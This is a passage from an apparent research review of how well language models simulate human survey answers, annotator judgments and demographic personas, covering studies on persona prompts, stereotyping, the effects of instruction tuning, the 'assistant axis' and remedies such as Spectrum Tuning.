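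Random answers would have scored 0.25, and the two largest Llama and Gemma models did worse. Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying the majority opinion, which is enough for a user who only wants to know what most people in a group think. But in 88% of cases it gave a single answer more than 99.9% probability, so the scoring penalized it heavily for leaving out the minority.

### Right frequencies, wrong combinations

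Even a model that gets the minority's size right may not get its members right. In this invented example, two policies each have the support of half the population:

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Support both policies | 10% | 25% |
| Support only the first | 40% | 25% |
| Support only the second | 40% | 25% |
| Support neither | 10% | 25% |

The simulation matches the real survey exactly on each question taken alone, with 50% supporting each policy in both columns. But most real supporters of one policy oppose the other (a correlation of −0.6), while the simulated answers are uncorrelated. A politician who relied on the simulation would expect 25% of voters to support both policies, when only 10% do.

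Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of error in simulated answers to the World Values Survey. They tested persona prompts and OpinionGPT, a version of phi-3 with separate add-ons fine-tuned on Reddit forums where particular groups answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. For both the simulated and the real data, they averaged each of ten groups' answers to 175 questions and calculated how every pair of questions correlated across the groups. They then compared the two patterns of correlations.

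On single questions, fine-tuning was the better method. It brought the answers closer to the real ones for all ten groups, and for eight of them the improvement was larger than with persona prompts. It also increased the variety of answers, often beyond the human level, where persona prompts had reduced it. On the relationships between questions, the order was reversed:

| | Match with real correlations, by question | By topic |
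|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Two random halves of the real survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Williams and colleagues suggest that the separate add-ons become inconsistent with one another, while a single prompted model keeps its groups consistent. Persona prompts also score low here, at 0.158 out of a possible 0.999. The test covers one small model, and with only ten groups, a few badly wrong averages can distort many of the correlations. Because it uses group averages, it also can't show whether individual simulated people hold sensible combinations of views, as the invented table does.

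Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real answers before asking for the twelfth, and found that it reproduced the associations between answers very well. Williams and colleagues gave phi-3 only the name of a group, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this. Keeping a person's answers consistent is hard when the model produces each one separately. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this problem by generating a whole respondent rather than isolated answers.

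### Steering the model that gives the rewards

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to score possible answers. If a demographic prompt could make the reward model score answers as a given group would, developers might use the prompted reward model to train language models for that group.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this on open reward models. She had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, then converted these scores, or rewards, into a distribution. An answer with reward r gets a share equal to eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all the answers. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

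She then added the same three kinds of group prompt that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Most of the models matched the groups' opinions better without these prompts. The prompts' effects were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. Prompting also made some models more likely to reward stereotypes and one model less likely.

This is weaker evidence against persona prompts than it may seem, because developers train reward models to rank answers, not to play a role or estimate how many people would choose each answer. But the evidence still suggests that naming a group in the prompt isn't enough to make the scoring fair to that group.

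### Why surveys may be easier than essays

A survey question offers a few options, often in a natural order. A model that has learned only that older people are somewhat more religious can use this to shift its answers in roughly the right direction. To write an essay as a religious older person, it would also have to decide what she would remember, what she would leave out and how she would phrase it. The admission essays in Lee and colleagues' study were hundreds of words long, which gave the models more chances to sound wrong.

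Pollsters have also published a great deal about what groups think, so a model trained on their results may be able to estimate a group's answer without imitating anyone. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's argument that agreement with published results can't show whether a model is estimating from those results or imitating the group's members. Errors of 2 points on presidential approval and 12.8 on less familiar questions are what one would expect if models rely partly on published polls. Models have no comparable poll results to rely on when asked to describe a summer as a first-generation student would.

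Errors about individuals also matter less in surveys, because they can cancel out in a group's average. Argyle and colleagues expected only that the simulated group's answers would have the right distribution, not that each simulated person would answer like the matching human. An admissions officer, however, reads one applicant's essay at a time.

The prompts also differ. The most successful survey simulations included the person's party, ideology or earlier answers, which are close to what the researchers wanted to predict, while the admission essay prompts contained only demographic facts. Surveys simulated from demographics alone would be a fairer comparison, and Bisbee and colleagues found much larger errors on political subjects with such prompts.

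Success with surveys may therefore be weak evidence of success in writing. Liu and colleagues found that the side a model chose in a multiple-choice question matched the side it was easier to steer toward in written statements only 51.5% of the time. The models had no persona when they answered the multiple-choice questions, so this doesn't show that steering fails to carry over from surveys to writing, but it is a reason not to assume that it carries over.

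*Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared real and simulated people in open-ended interviews about changing their behaviour. The simulated participants rarely contradicted their backstories, but they left out things an ordinary person in their situation would have mentioned. Most of the real participants talked about retirement, including how it had changed how much they exercised, but the simulated ones didn't, even when their age and illnesses implied that they had retired.

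## Simulated judgments compared with those of real annotators

Pollsters publish what Americans think of the president, but to predict what Black readers think of a particular Reddit comment, a model has to apply what it knows about the group to a text that no poll has covered. Its answer is still a point on a scale, so researchers can score it as easily as a survey answer.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 971 annotators, people who rate texts for researchers, with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The annotators had given 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, judging how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The ratings come from a collection that accompanies *Beyond Demographics* (2025) and records each annotator's gender, age, race and education.

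### Scoring a profile

Each prompt showed the model a text and five options, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive" in the case of the Reddit comments. Some prompts began with a profile of one or two attributes, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." The researchers didn't ask for a single answer. They read off the probability that the model gave to each option and compared this distribution, p, with the ratings of the matching group, q:

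s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4

EMD is the earth mover's distance, and 4 is the largest value it can take on a five-point scale. The effect of a profile, Δs, is positive if the profile brought the model closer to the group:

Δs = s(with profile, group) − s(without profile, group)

In the example of the four men and four women who rated one comment, two men chose the second point on the scale and two the third. Llama 70B, told that it was a man, gave the five points probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01. These are the running totals at the first four points:

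| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, man profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With the profile, the gaps between the model and the men are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01. They add up to 0.35, so s is 1 − 0.35/4, or about 0.91. Without the profile, the gaps add up to 0.97 and s is about 0.76. The profile raised s by about 0.15.

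With the woman profile, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Its average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.62 to 0.05, which was further from the women's average of 0.375. But s rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model now gave some weight to the option that half the women had chosen.

### Whose ratings the models give by default

Without a profile, the models matched White annotators best. The average gap in s between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Multiplying by 4 turns these gaps back into distances, which are like moving 36% of the probability by one point on the scale for base models and 19% for instruction-tuned ones.

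Every model was also closest to college-educated annotators across the three tasks combined, although on offensiveness nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The models were almost equally close to men and women. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, while base models were generally closest to the oldest.

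Some of the racial gap comes from the data rather than the models, because groups with fewer annotators per text get lower scores even when the model predicts their judgments equally well. The average text had only six ratings in total, and for many texts just one came from a Black or Asian annotator. Suppose that 60% of a group would choose the lowest point on the scale for some text and 40% the middle one. A model that predicts exactly this would score 1 against a large sample of the group. But if only one member of the group rated the text, the same prediction is compared with a single rating and scores 0.76 on average.

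Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group and text. The gaps for base models shrank a lot, and some reversed. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models shrank too, but every one of these models still matched White annotators better than Black ones. The order of the groups for instruction-tuned models is therefore credible, but the size of the gaps is doubtful.

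When s is computed against a single rating, a model can also score better by ignoring a group's minority. In the same invented case, a model that put all its probability on the lowest point would average 0.80, beating the model that matched the group's ratings exactly. Because the study has so few ratings per text, it is better evidence about where a group's ratings are centered than about how much its members disagree.

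### Gains and losses behind an average of zero

Adding a profile raised s for 10 of the 11 base models, and the average gain across all 11 was 0.014. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, so almost any change to that distribution might have raised s. But the gain was larger, 0.032, when the researchers counted only how often a model's most probable option was also the group's most common rating, so the profiles apparently moved base models toward the right answer.

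With a profile, five of the 12 instruction-tuned models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was about zero. They were still better raters than the base models, because without a profile they were 0.077 ahead, several times what a base model gained from one. Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of their size), but across all 23 models, size had practically no relationship with the benefit of a profile (a correlation of 0.016).

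Although the average effect was zero, profiles had opposite effects for different groups of annotators. For instruction-tuned models, they helped with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They hurt with Asian annotators, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black annotators, for whom Δs was −0.033. On average, a user who asked one of these models to answer as a Black annotator would have gotten better results by leaving race out of the prompt.

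Nearly all the harm was in judgments of offensiveness. The Black profile lowered the score on these by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one point in the wrong direction, and the profile of a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. The score for Black annotators fell by 0.018 on intimacy, and no minority profile lowered the score on politeness.

By contrast, a profile helped the base models with every group. Eleven of the models came in both base and instruction-trained versions, so instruction training probably caused the uneven effects.

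The losses grew when the researchers reworded the prompts in the interview format that had reduced stereotypes in the self-descriptions studied by Lutz and colleagues. The average effect on instruction-tuned models fell by a further 0.020 and was negative for all 16 groups.

Refusals don't explain the results either. The five options together received at least 99.7% of the probability in every instruction-tuned model, and adding a profile barely changed this. (The prompt ended with an open bracket, though, which leaves a model little choice but to pick a letter. The same models might refuse more often in an ordinary chat.)

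### Is the change a stereotype?

If a model exaggerates a group's views, giving it that group's profile should change its ratings by more than the group's real ratings differ from those of annotators overall. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these two amounts using average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Black annotators rated the Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall. The Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.080, about one and a half times the real difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than the overall average, but the woman profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

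This is good evidence of stereotyping for women, where there was no real difference to exaggerate. For other groups the comparison is less straightforward, because it works only if the model starts from the average human rating. Suppose a model's default is 0.10 above that average and a group's real ratings are 0.06 above it. Without a profile, the model's error for that group is 0.04. A profile that adds exactly 0.06 reproduces the group's difference but increases the error to 0.10. Something like this seems to have happened with Black men. Their profile raised the offensiveness ratings by 0.063, against a real difference of 0.061, but the match with their ratings got worse.

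Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes any change that all profiles have in common. These differences follow from the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report:

| | Real annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
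| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

The exaggeration on offensiveness remains, and base models get the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly right. But instruction-tuned models do well in two of the other rows. The researchers count the Asian profile on politeness as a failure because it raised the models' ratings, while Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average. But the White profile raised them even more, so the models rated emails as less polite for an Asian annotator than for a White one, by about the right amount. The instruction-tuned models get the direction of the difference wrong in two rows. "Stereotype" fairly describes the offensiveness results, but in the other rows the models seem to capture some differences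 between groups and miss others.

The change common to the profiles strongly affects the scores. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). On politeness, higher ratings improved the match (correlation 0.75), because the models had underrated the emails, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58. Only five of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A positive Δs can therefore mean only that a profile happened to correct a general error, without the model taking on anyone's perspective.

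### Earlier results on the same texts

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), Sun, Choi and colleagues had already tested prompts that specify race or gender on the same Reddit comments and emails. The 2025 version covers nine models, including GPT-4. They asked each model, for example, how offensive a White person would find a text, and measured how far its rating was from the group's average rating.

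By default, all nine models gave politeness ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, and most did the same for offensiveness. These gaps have the same weakness as the ones above, since an average of one or two ratings is noisy, and a model's ratings will be further from it than from an average of many.

Their results for individual prompts look uneven, much like those in the newer study. Asking about a White person reduced the error on offensiveness in eight of the nine models. Asking about a Black person reduced it in three models and increased it in three others, including Mistral 7B (by 0.31 points on a five-point scale) and Qwen2.5 7B (by 0.27). On politeness, asking about a Black person increased GPT-4's error by 0.13.

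One of the three improvements, GPT-3.5's apparent gain for Black annotators, is doubtful because it can only come from the 29% of comments that the model rated. GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid rating for 1.3% of the comments when the prompt named no group, 23.1% when it mentioned a White person and 71.1% when it mentioned a Black person. GPT-4 always gave a rating, so these failures seem to be a feature of particular models rather than of the method, but they are easy to miss in a study that reports only the accuracy of the answers.

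### Adding more attributes

Race or gender alone may give a model too little information about a person. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five tasks, with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For four of the tasks, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They weighted kappa so that an error of two points on the scale counts four times as much as an error of one.

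The best prompts usually had one to three attributes, and a prompt with every attribute was never the best. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation, then fell to 0.271 with all eight attributes. But DeepSeek did best on the sentiment task with five attributes, and Llama did best on an emotion task with four or five.

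The advantage of small sets of attributes over the full set is a little less impressive than it sounds. Eight attributes can form 255 combinations, and only one contains all eight, so that one would hardly ever come first if the scores varied purely by luck. A small set chosen because it did best on these texts may also do less well on new ones. And using all eight attributes was sometimes better than using none. Qwen's kappa on toxicity was 0.157 without a profile, 0.294 with the best three attributes and 0.240 with all eight.

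For many tasks the best number of attributes was zero. On politeness, four of the five models agreed with annotators best when the prompt didn't mention demographics at all, and on offensiveness three did. These are the kappas for politeness:

| | No profile | Age | Education | Gender | Occupation | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.383 | 0.408 | 0.411 | 0.407 |
| Llama | 0.349 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.267 | 0.252 |
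| Qwen | 0.435 | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek | 0.244 | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Mistral | 0.448 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.353 |

For Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, agreement falls by a similar amount whichever attribute the prompt mentions. The likely reason is that adding a profile also changed the question. Without a profile, the researchers asked the model to rate the text, and with one, they asked how a certain kind of person would rate it. Much of the drop may therefore have little to do with age or race.

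Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tested whether an attribute helps more when it better explains why annotators disagree. They found no significant relationship in 25 combinations of model and task, though with only five to nine attributes per task, only a strong relationship would have shown up. They suggest that an attribute helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways. If so, this is a further hint that the gains don't come from capturing different perspectives, because a profile has few differences to reproduce when the subgroups already agree.

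### Profiles that shouldn't matter

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude with the equivalent of a medical trial's placebo. Some prompts gave the annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompts gave a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favorite color and something the person enjoys, such as sleep. If a house number changes the ratings as much as race does, the effect of race is little evidence that the model is responding to race in particular.

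They report notable effects of gender, race and age, where earlier studies had found no consistent pattern. The content of a profile therefore seems to make some difference, at least in those two models, but this doesn't show that the models' judgments match those of the people described. Neither Occhipinti and colleagues nor Kamruzzaman and colleagues included placebo profiles, so their results don't show how much of each gain or loss any profile would have produced, whatever its content.

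### Estimating a group instead of playing a member

The strongest evidence in favor of simulated judgments comes from prompts that ask a model to estimate how a group would answer rather than adopt a persona. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five real members' answers. It was also more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

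The reason is mostly statistical. One member's yes or no is a very rough guide to what the whole group thinks. If a group is evenly split on a comment, the percentage among four randomly chosen members is typically off by 25 points. A model can match that accuracy without understanding the group deeply. The result is useful to someone who can afford only one or two annotators per text, but much less useful to someone who can afford 20.

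A model that is good at judging what people in general find toxic will do well for both women and men, so doing well for both doesn't show that it has learned how the groups differ. When Amin and colleagues separated sensitivity to a particular group from general rating skill, they found conditions in which people kept an advantage over models. They still recommend human judgment for rare groups and for narrow groups defined by several attributes, which are the ones researchers are most tempted to use a model for.

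A yes-or-no question also makes the task easier, because a single percentage fully describes the group's answers, whereas an average on a five-point scale does not.

Demographic information helps little in predicting how individuals will rate a text. *Beyond Demographics* found that even training a model on annotators' demographics did not significantly improve its predictions of each person's ratings. Training it on each person's earlier ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

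### Choosing what to do

In Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, the behavior to imitate was a long series of choices rather than a single rating of a comment. The 175 human participants played a game in which they brewed potions by finding the right ingredients in the right order. In each of 144 rounds, they chose which of six potions to attempt. Nobody paid them for learning the recipes or told them there would be a test at the end.

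People tried different potions, gradually learned the recipes, and then often practiced them in rotation. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and repeated it. It brewed its chosen potion successfully in 87% of rounds, compared with 40% for people. But on the final test of all six recipes, it scored 22% and people scored 64%.

The researchers then told the models to act as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit, and to respond naturally. They measured the variety of goals by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of rounds spent on potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who attempts only one potion and 1.79 for one who divides the rounds equally among all six.

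| | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as student | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals (entropy) | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| Same potion as in the last round | 54% | 93% | 95% | 53% | 33% |
| Complete cycles through the potions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.3 |

The persona had almost no effect on GPT-5, and the small effect it had was in the wrong direction. Without the persona, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated goals about as often as people did and rotated through them nearly as often, but with the student persona it rotated through them five times as often as real students did.

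The prompt described the participants' situation but did not indicate how they behaved, so a model had to know already that students in such experiments explore. The models are from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its entropy further, to 0.04. Molinaro and colleagues also had the newer GPT-5.4 play without a persona, using a web page like the one people had used, and its entropy was still only 0.30.

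## Models compared before and after instruction training

GPT-5 kept brewing the same potion after researchers told it to act as a student, and instruction-tuned judges matched Black annotators less well when prompted to answer as a Black annotator. These failures have at least three possible explanations. Instruction training may have distorted the voices the model learned from its original text. The voices may instead be intact, but the model may stay close to one character, the helpful assistant, in every role. Or the model may be doing about as well as anyone could, because a demographic label reveals so little about a person.

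These explanations call for different remedies. Developers can change how they train a model or reduce its tendency to respond as the assistant character, but if the label is the problem, only better information about the person will help.

### How training changes the effect of a label

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared seven trained models with their six base models (two of the seven share one). All had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short statement about one of 57 attributes, such as gender, country, sleep quality or risk tolerance, followed by a question with two answers, A and B.

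The effect of an attribute is measured as the change it makes in the log odds of answer A, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. Suppose a base model chooses A 50% of the time as a cautious person and 73% of the time as a risk-taker. The log odds are 0 and about 1, so the effect is about 1. If the trained version chooses A 50% and 88% of the time, the log odds are 0 and about 2, so training has doubled the effect. The gain is the trained model's effect divided by the base model's, which here is about 2.

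The simplest possibility is that instruction training multiplies every persona effect by the same number, which Zhou and colleagues call shared scaling. They compared this with using a separate multiplier for each of 171 combinations of attribute and question type. They fitted both versions on 181 questions and used them to predict the trained models' answers to 45 new ones.

Models generally still responded to personas after instruction training, with average effects between 0.76 and 4.96 times those in the base models. But the change was uneven. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of training amplified the effects of 157 of the 171 combinations but shrank the effects of gender for all three types of question. Scaling the effects separately predicted the new answers better than scaling them all by the same factor, but it lowered the typical error only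 from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, or about 4%. Separate scaling also significantly improved predictions for Qwen2.5, though this result didn't hold in every robustness check. So there is good evidence that training distorts persona effects in at least one model, but the predictable part of the distortion is small.

The distortion seems to arise mainly when a model learns to copy example answers. In the three models where Zhou and colleagues could separate the training stages, scaling all persona effects by a shared factor left 63% to 97% of the error that came from assuming this stage changed nothing. For the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, such scaling left only 22% to 31% of the corresponding error, because this stage mostly strengthened or weakened the persona effects together.

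If every model distorted gender in the same way, one correction could work for all of them. To test this, the researchers used each model's pattern of gains to predict the other six models, adjusting only the pattern's overall strength. The transferred pattern did worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 transfers, and the difference was statistically significant in 29 of those 40.

A pattern borrowed from another model can be worse than none. Suppose training multiplies the effect of age by 1.1 and that of gender by 0.9 in one model, but by 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Shared scaling uses a multiplier of 1 for both effects and is off by 0.1 for each. The first model's pattern, even at its best overall strength, is off by about 0.2 in the second. When the researchers added another adjustable number that could weaken or switch off the borrowed pattern, the significant losses disappeared, but the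 median benefit over shared scaling was almost zero.

Rewording the prompt also changed the pattern of gains within a single model. In all six pairs tested, estimating the gains afresh predicted the answers better than reusing the old pattern with a new overall strength. The old pattern often remained useful when only the worked examples in the prompt changed. Putting a trait into a full personal profile reduced its effect in the base models to between 2% and 10% of its size when the trait stood alone. A researcher who has measured the effect of "woman" in one short prompt therefore can't assume it will be the same in another model, or in a longer prompt for the same model.

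### What calibration can and cannot repair

Zhou and colleagues also compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. In six of eight model families, the version whose answers changed more with the persona matched the respondents' answers less well. That version was always the instruction-trained one, so the comparison doesn't show that responsiveness itself causes the poorer match.

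Much of the problem was overconfidence, which temperature calibration can reduce. The method divides all of a model's log odds by one positive number, chosen to fit human answers. Suppose a trained model predicts that 99.8% of married people and 99.3% of single people would answer yes. The log odds are about 6 and 5. Dividing them by 6 gives 73% and 70%, which is far more plausible. But if the real figures are 70% for married people and 73% for single people, the calibrated model still has the groups in the wrong order, because dividing by a positive number can't reverse them.

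For Qwen2.5, choosing the version that responded more to age and sex added 1.26 to the prediction loss. For comparison, a 50/50 guess has a total loss of 0.69. After calibration, the added loss was at most 0.005 in every model family.

After instruction training, models still often put groups in the wrong order. The researchers compared models on 141 real differences of at least 5 points between groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering, or whether people lived in a metropolitan area. When the human respondents were split in half, the direction of the difference in one half matched the other 95% of the time. Instruction-trained models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, and base models 54% to 70%. Training made a significant difference only in Llama-3.1, raising accuracy by 16 points.

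This is strong evidence that instruction training doesn't cause all of the failures. It made these models overconfident, but they were already poor at predicting which group would agree more. The result may not hold for larger models, which could have learned more about the groups. It also may not hold for judgments of texts, where profiles improved base models' results for every group but worsened instruction-tuned models' results for some.

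The evidence that instruction training hurts steering is stronger when prompts use examples instead of labels. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models from three families several examples of what they had to predict, such as a person's earlier survey answers. The instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the instruction-tuned models did significantly better in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two.

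So the models could still learn from examples in general, but they had more trouble when the examples had to override a strong expectation about the answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction training creates such expectations, perhaps because it focuses on tasks with one right answer, but they didn't test the cause.

### The assistant behind the role

Those strong expectations might come from the assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activations for each role into one vector, then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

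The main direction was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward the other. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the consultants' end. In the other nine directions the researchers checked, it was 27% to 50% of the range from the nearer end. The "Assistant Axis" is a closely related direction that runs from the average role to the default assistant.

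Lu and colleagues then pushed the models along this axis by changing their activations. They used 50 roles, such as lawyer and researcher, in which the models tended to keep identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After being pushed away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing harder made some models produce mystical or theatrical prose.

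This is causal evidence that the assistant character can keep a model from fully taking on a role. It doesn't show that the character causes demographic prompts to fail, because most of the roles were occupations or fantasies, and the researchers didn't compare the answers with those of real economists. A birthplace in São Paulo makes Qwen more responsive, but real economists may not talk the way it does.

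The assistant character seems to come only partly from instruction training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward this character, texts beginning "My job is to" more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Later training seems to build on descriptions of helpful people that the model has already read. The character may also be connected to the generated essays that classifiers attributed to children of graduates, but this is only a guess.

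In simulated conversations about writing, models stayed close to the assistant character throughout. Requests to edit or refine text tended to keep them there, while requests for a particular voice, such as a rougher or more ironic one, moved them away. An applicant who asks for polish may therefore get more of the assistant's voice than one who asks for a specific style, though the specific style won't necessarily be closer to the applicant's own.

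*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are better at estimating how a population's answers are distributed, while base models may keep more of the variety needed to imitate its members. This helps explain why asking a model what percentage of a group would give an answer can work when asking it to answer as a member doesn't. The paper suggests that an instruction-tuned model may be playing an assistant who is playing a member of the group, which would reduce variety twice. It also mentions a simpler possibility, that training makes all outputs less varied without any role-playing.

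### Persona collapse

Researchers use "persona collapse" for two related failures. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, use it to mean that a model takes the same approach whatever the situation. They compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. Of the human replies, 46% were supportive and reassuring, and most of the rest challenged the person asking or gave practical instructions. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 91% to nearly 100% of replies were reassuring.

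OLMo-3's base model gave reassuring replies 27% of the time. This rose to 70% after training on example answers and 78% after preference training, then ended at 74%. The increase supports the idea that training narrows a model's range, and the largest change again came from training on example answers. But the base model's approach hardly agreed with the one people took in the same situation, so its greater variety came with little skill in using it.

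In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "persona collapse" in a different sense, to mean that a model given many different personas produces answers that are too similar. They wrote 1,144 profiles, each with 26 attributes, and had eight instruction-tuned models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. To measure how much human variety the models covered, they calculated the share of 2,058 real people whose answers were close to those of at least one simulated person. This share ranged from 6% to 80%, and adding profiles did little to raise it.

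The models also exaggerated the traits they were given. In the models that followed the profiles most closely, people described as high and low on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical differences between groups of people, where two standard deviations would be huge. This is a little unfair because the profiles deliberately specify high and low levels. If real people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about four standard deviations. Even by this standard, Qwen3-32B's difference of 13.7 standard deviations is greatly exaggerated.

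The models mentioned gender in 89% of the simulated people's self-introductions and country in 86%, but age in 30% and social class in only 23%. This matters for a first-generation student, whose prompt may be mainly about class. In the admission essays, models had the opposite problem and repeated parents' education too often, but those prompts contained only a few facts. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't say whether instruction training caused the collapse.

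### How little a label reveals

*Beyond Demographics* provides the best evidence that the demographic label itself is a problem. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict ratings by 2,614 annotators from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number. They started from a base model and added a component that outputs ratings, so neither instruction training nor an assistant character can explain the results.

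For new texts rated by annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made practically no difference. For annotators it hadn't seen, neither demographics nor IDs improved predictions over the text alone.

The apparent benefit of demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits from her earlier ratings. Demographics gave no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had learned mostly about individuals and very little about groups. Other researchers have found demographics more useful than IDs, so the result may depend on the data and the type of model.

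A short calculation shows how this limits what any prompt can do. Suppose group membership explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers. Someone who knows every group's true average and predicts it for each member reduces the typical error by:

1 − √(1 − R²)

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, so knowing a person's politics reduces the typical error in predicting their confidence by less than 0.8%. An attribute that explained 10% would reduce it by about 5%. Telling a model to imitate the group more carefully can't raise this limit, because it adds no information about the person.

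The limit applies only to individuals, because a model could in principle reproduce a group's whole range of answers without knowing which member gave which one. So uninformative labels can't explain why Zhou and colleagues' models got the direction of so many group differences wrong, when another sample of people got 95% right, or why generated admission essays differed so much from everyone's. They do explain why an applicant shouldn't expect a model to write in her own voice when given four facts about her.

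### Remedies that change the model

Sorensen and colleagues tried to restore a model's range by changing its training. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable answers. Each training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to survey questions. The model learns to predict each output in turn.

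Before the first output, the model has only the description, so its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each output really occurs. Suppose 60% of people answer yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85, because it gives almost no probability to the answer of the other 40%. For later outputs, the model can also learn from the earlier ones what this particular person tends to say.

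These are the results for Gemma 3 12B on data from outside the training set:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a person's next survey answer | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Loss on those answers (lower is better) | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Divergence from human answers to international opinion questions (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |

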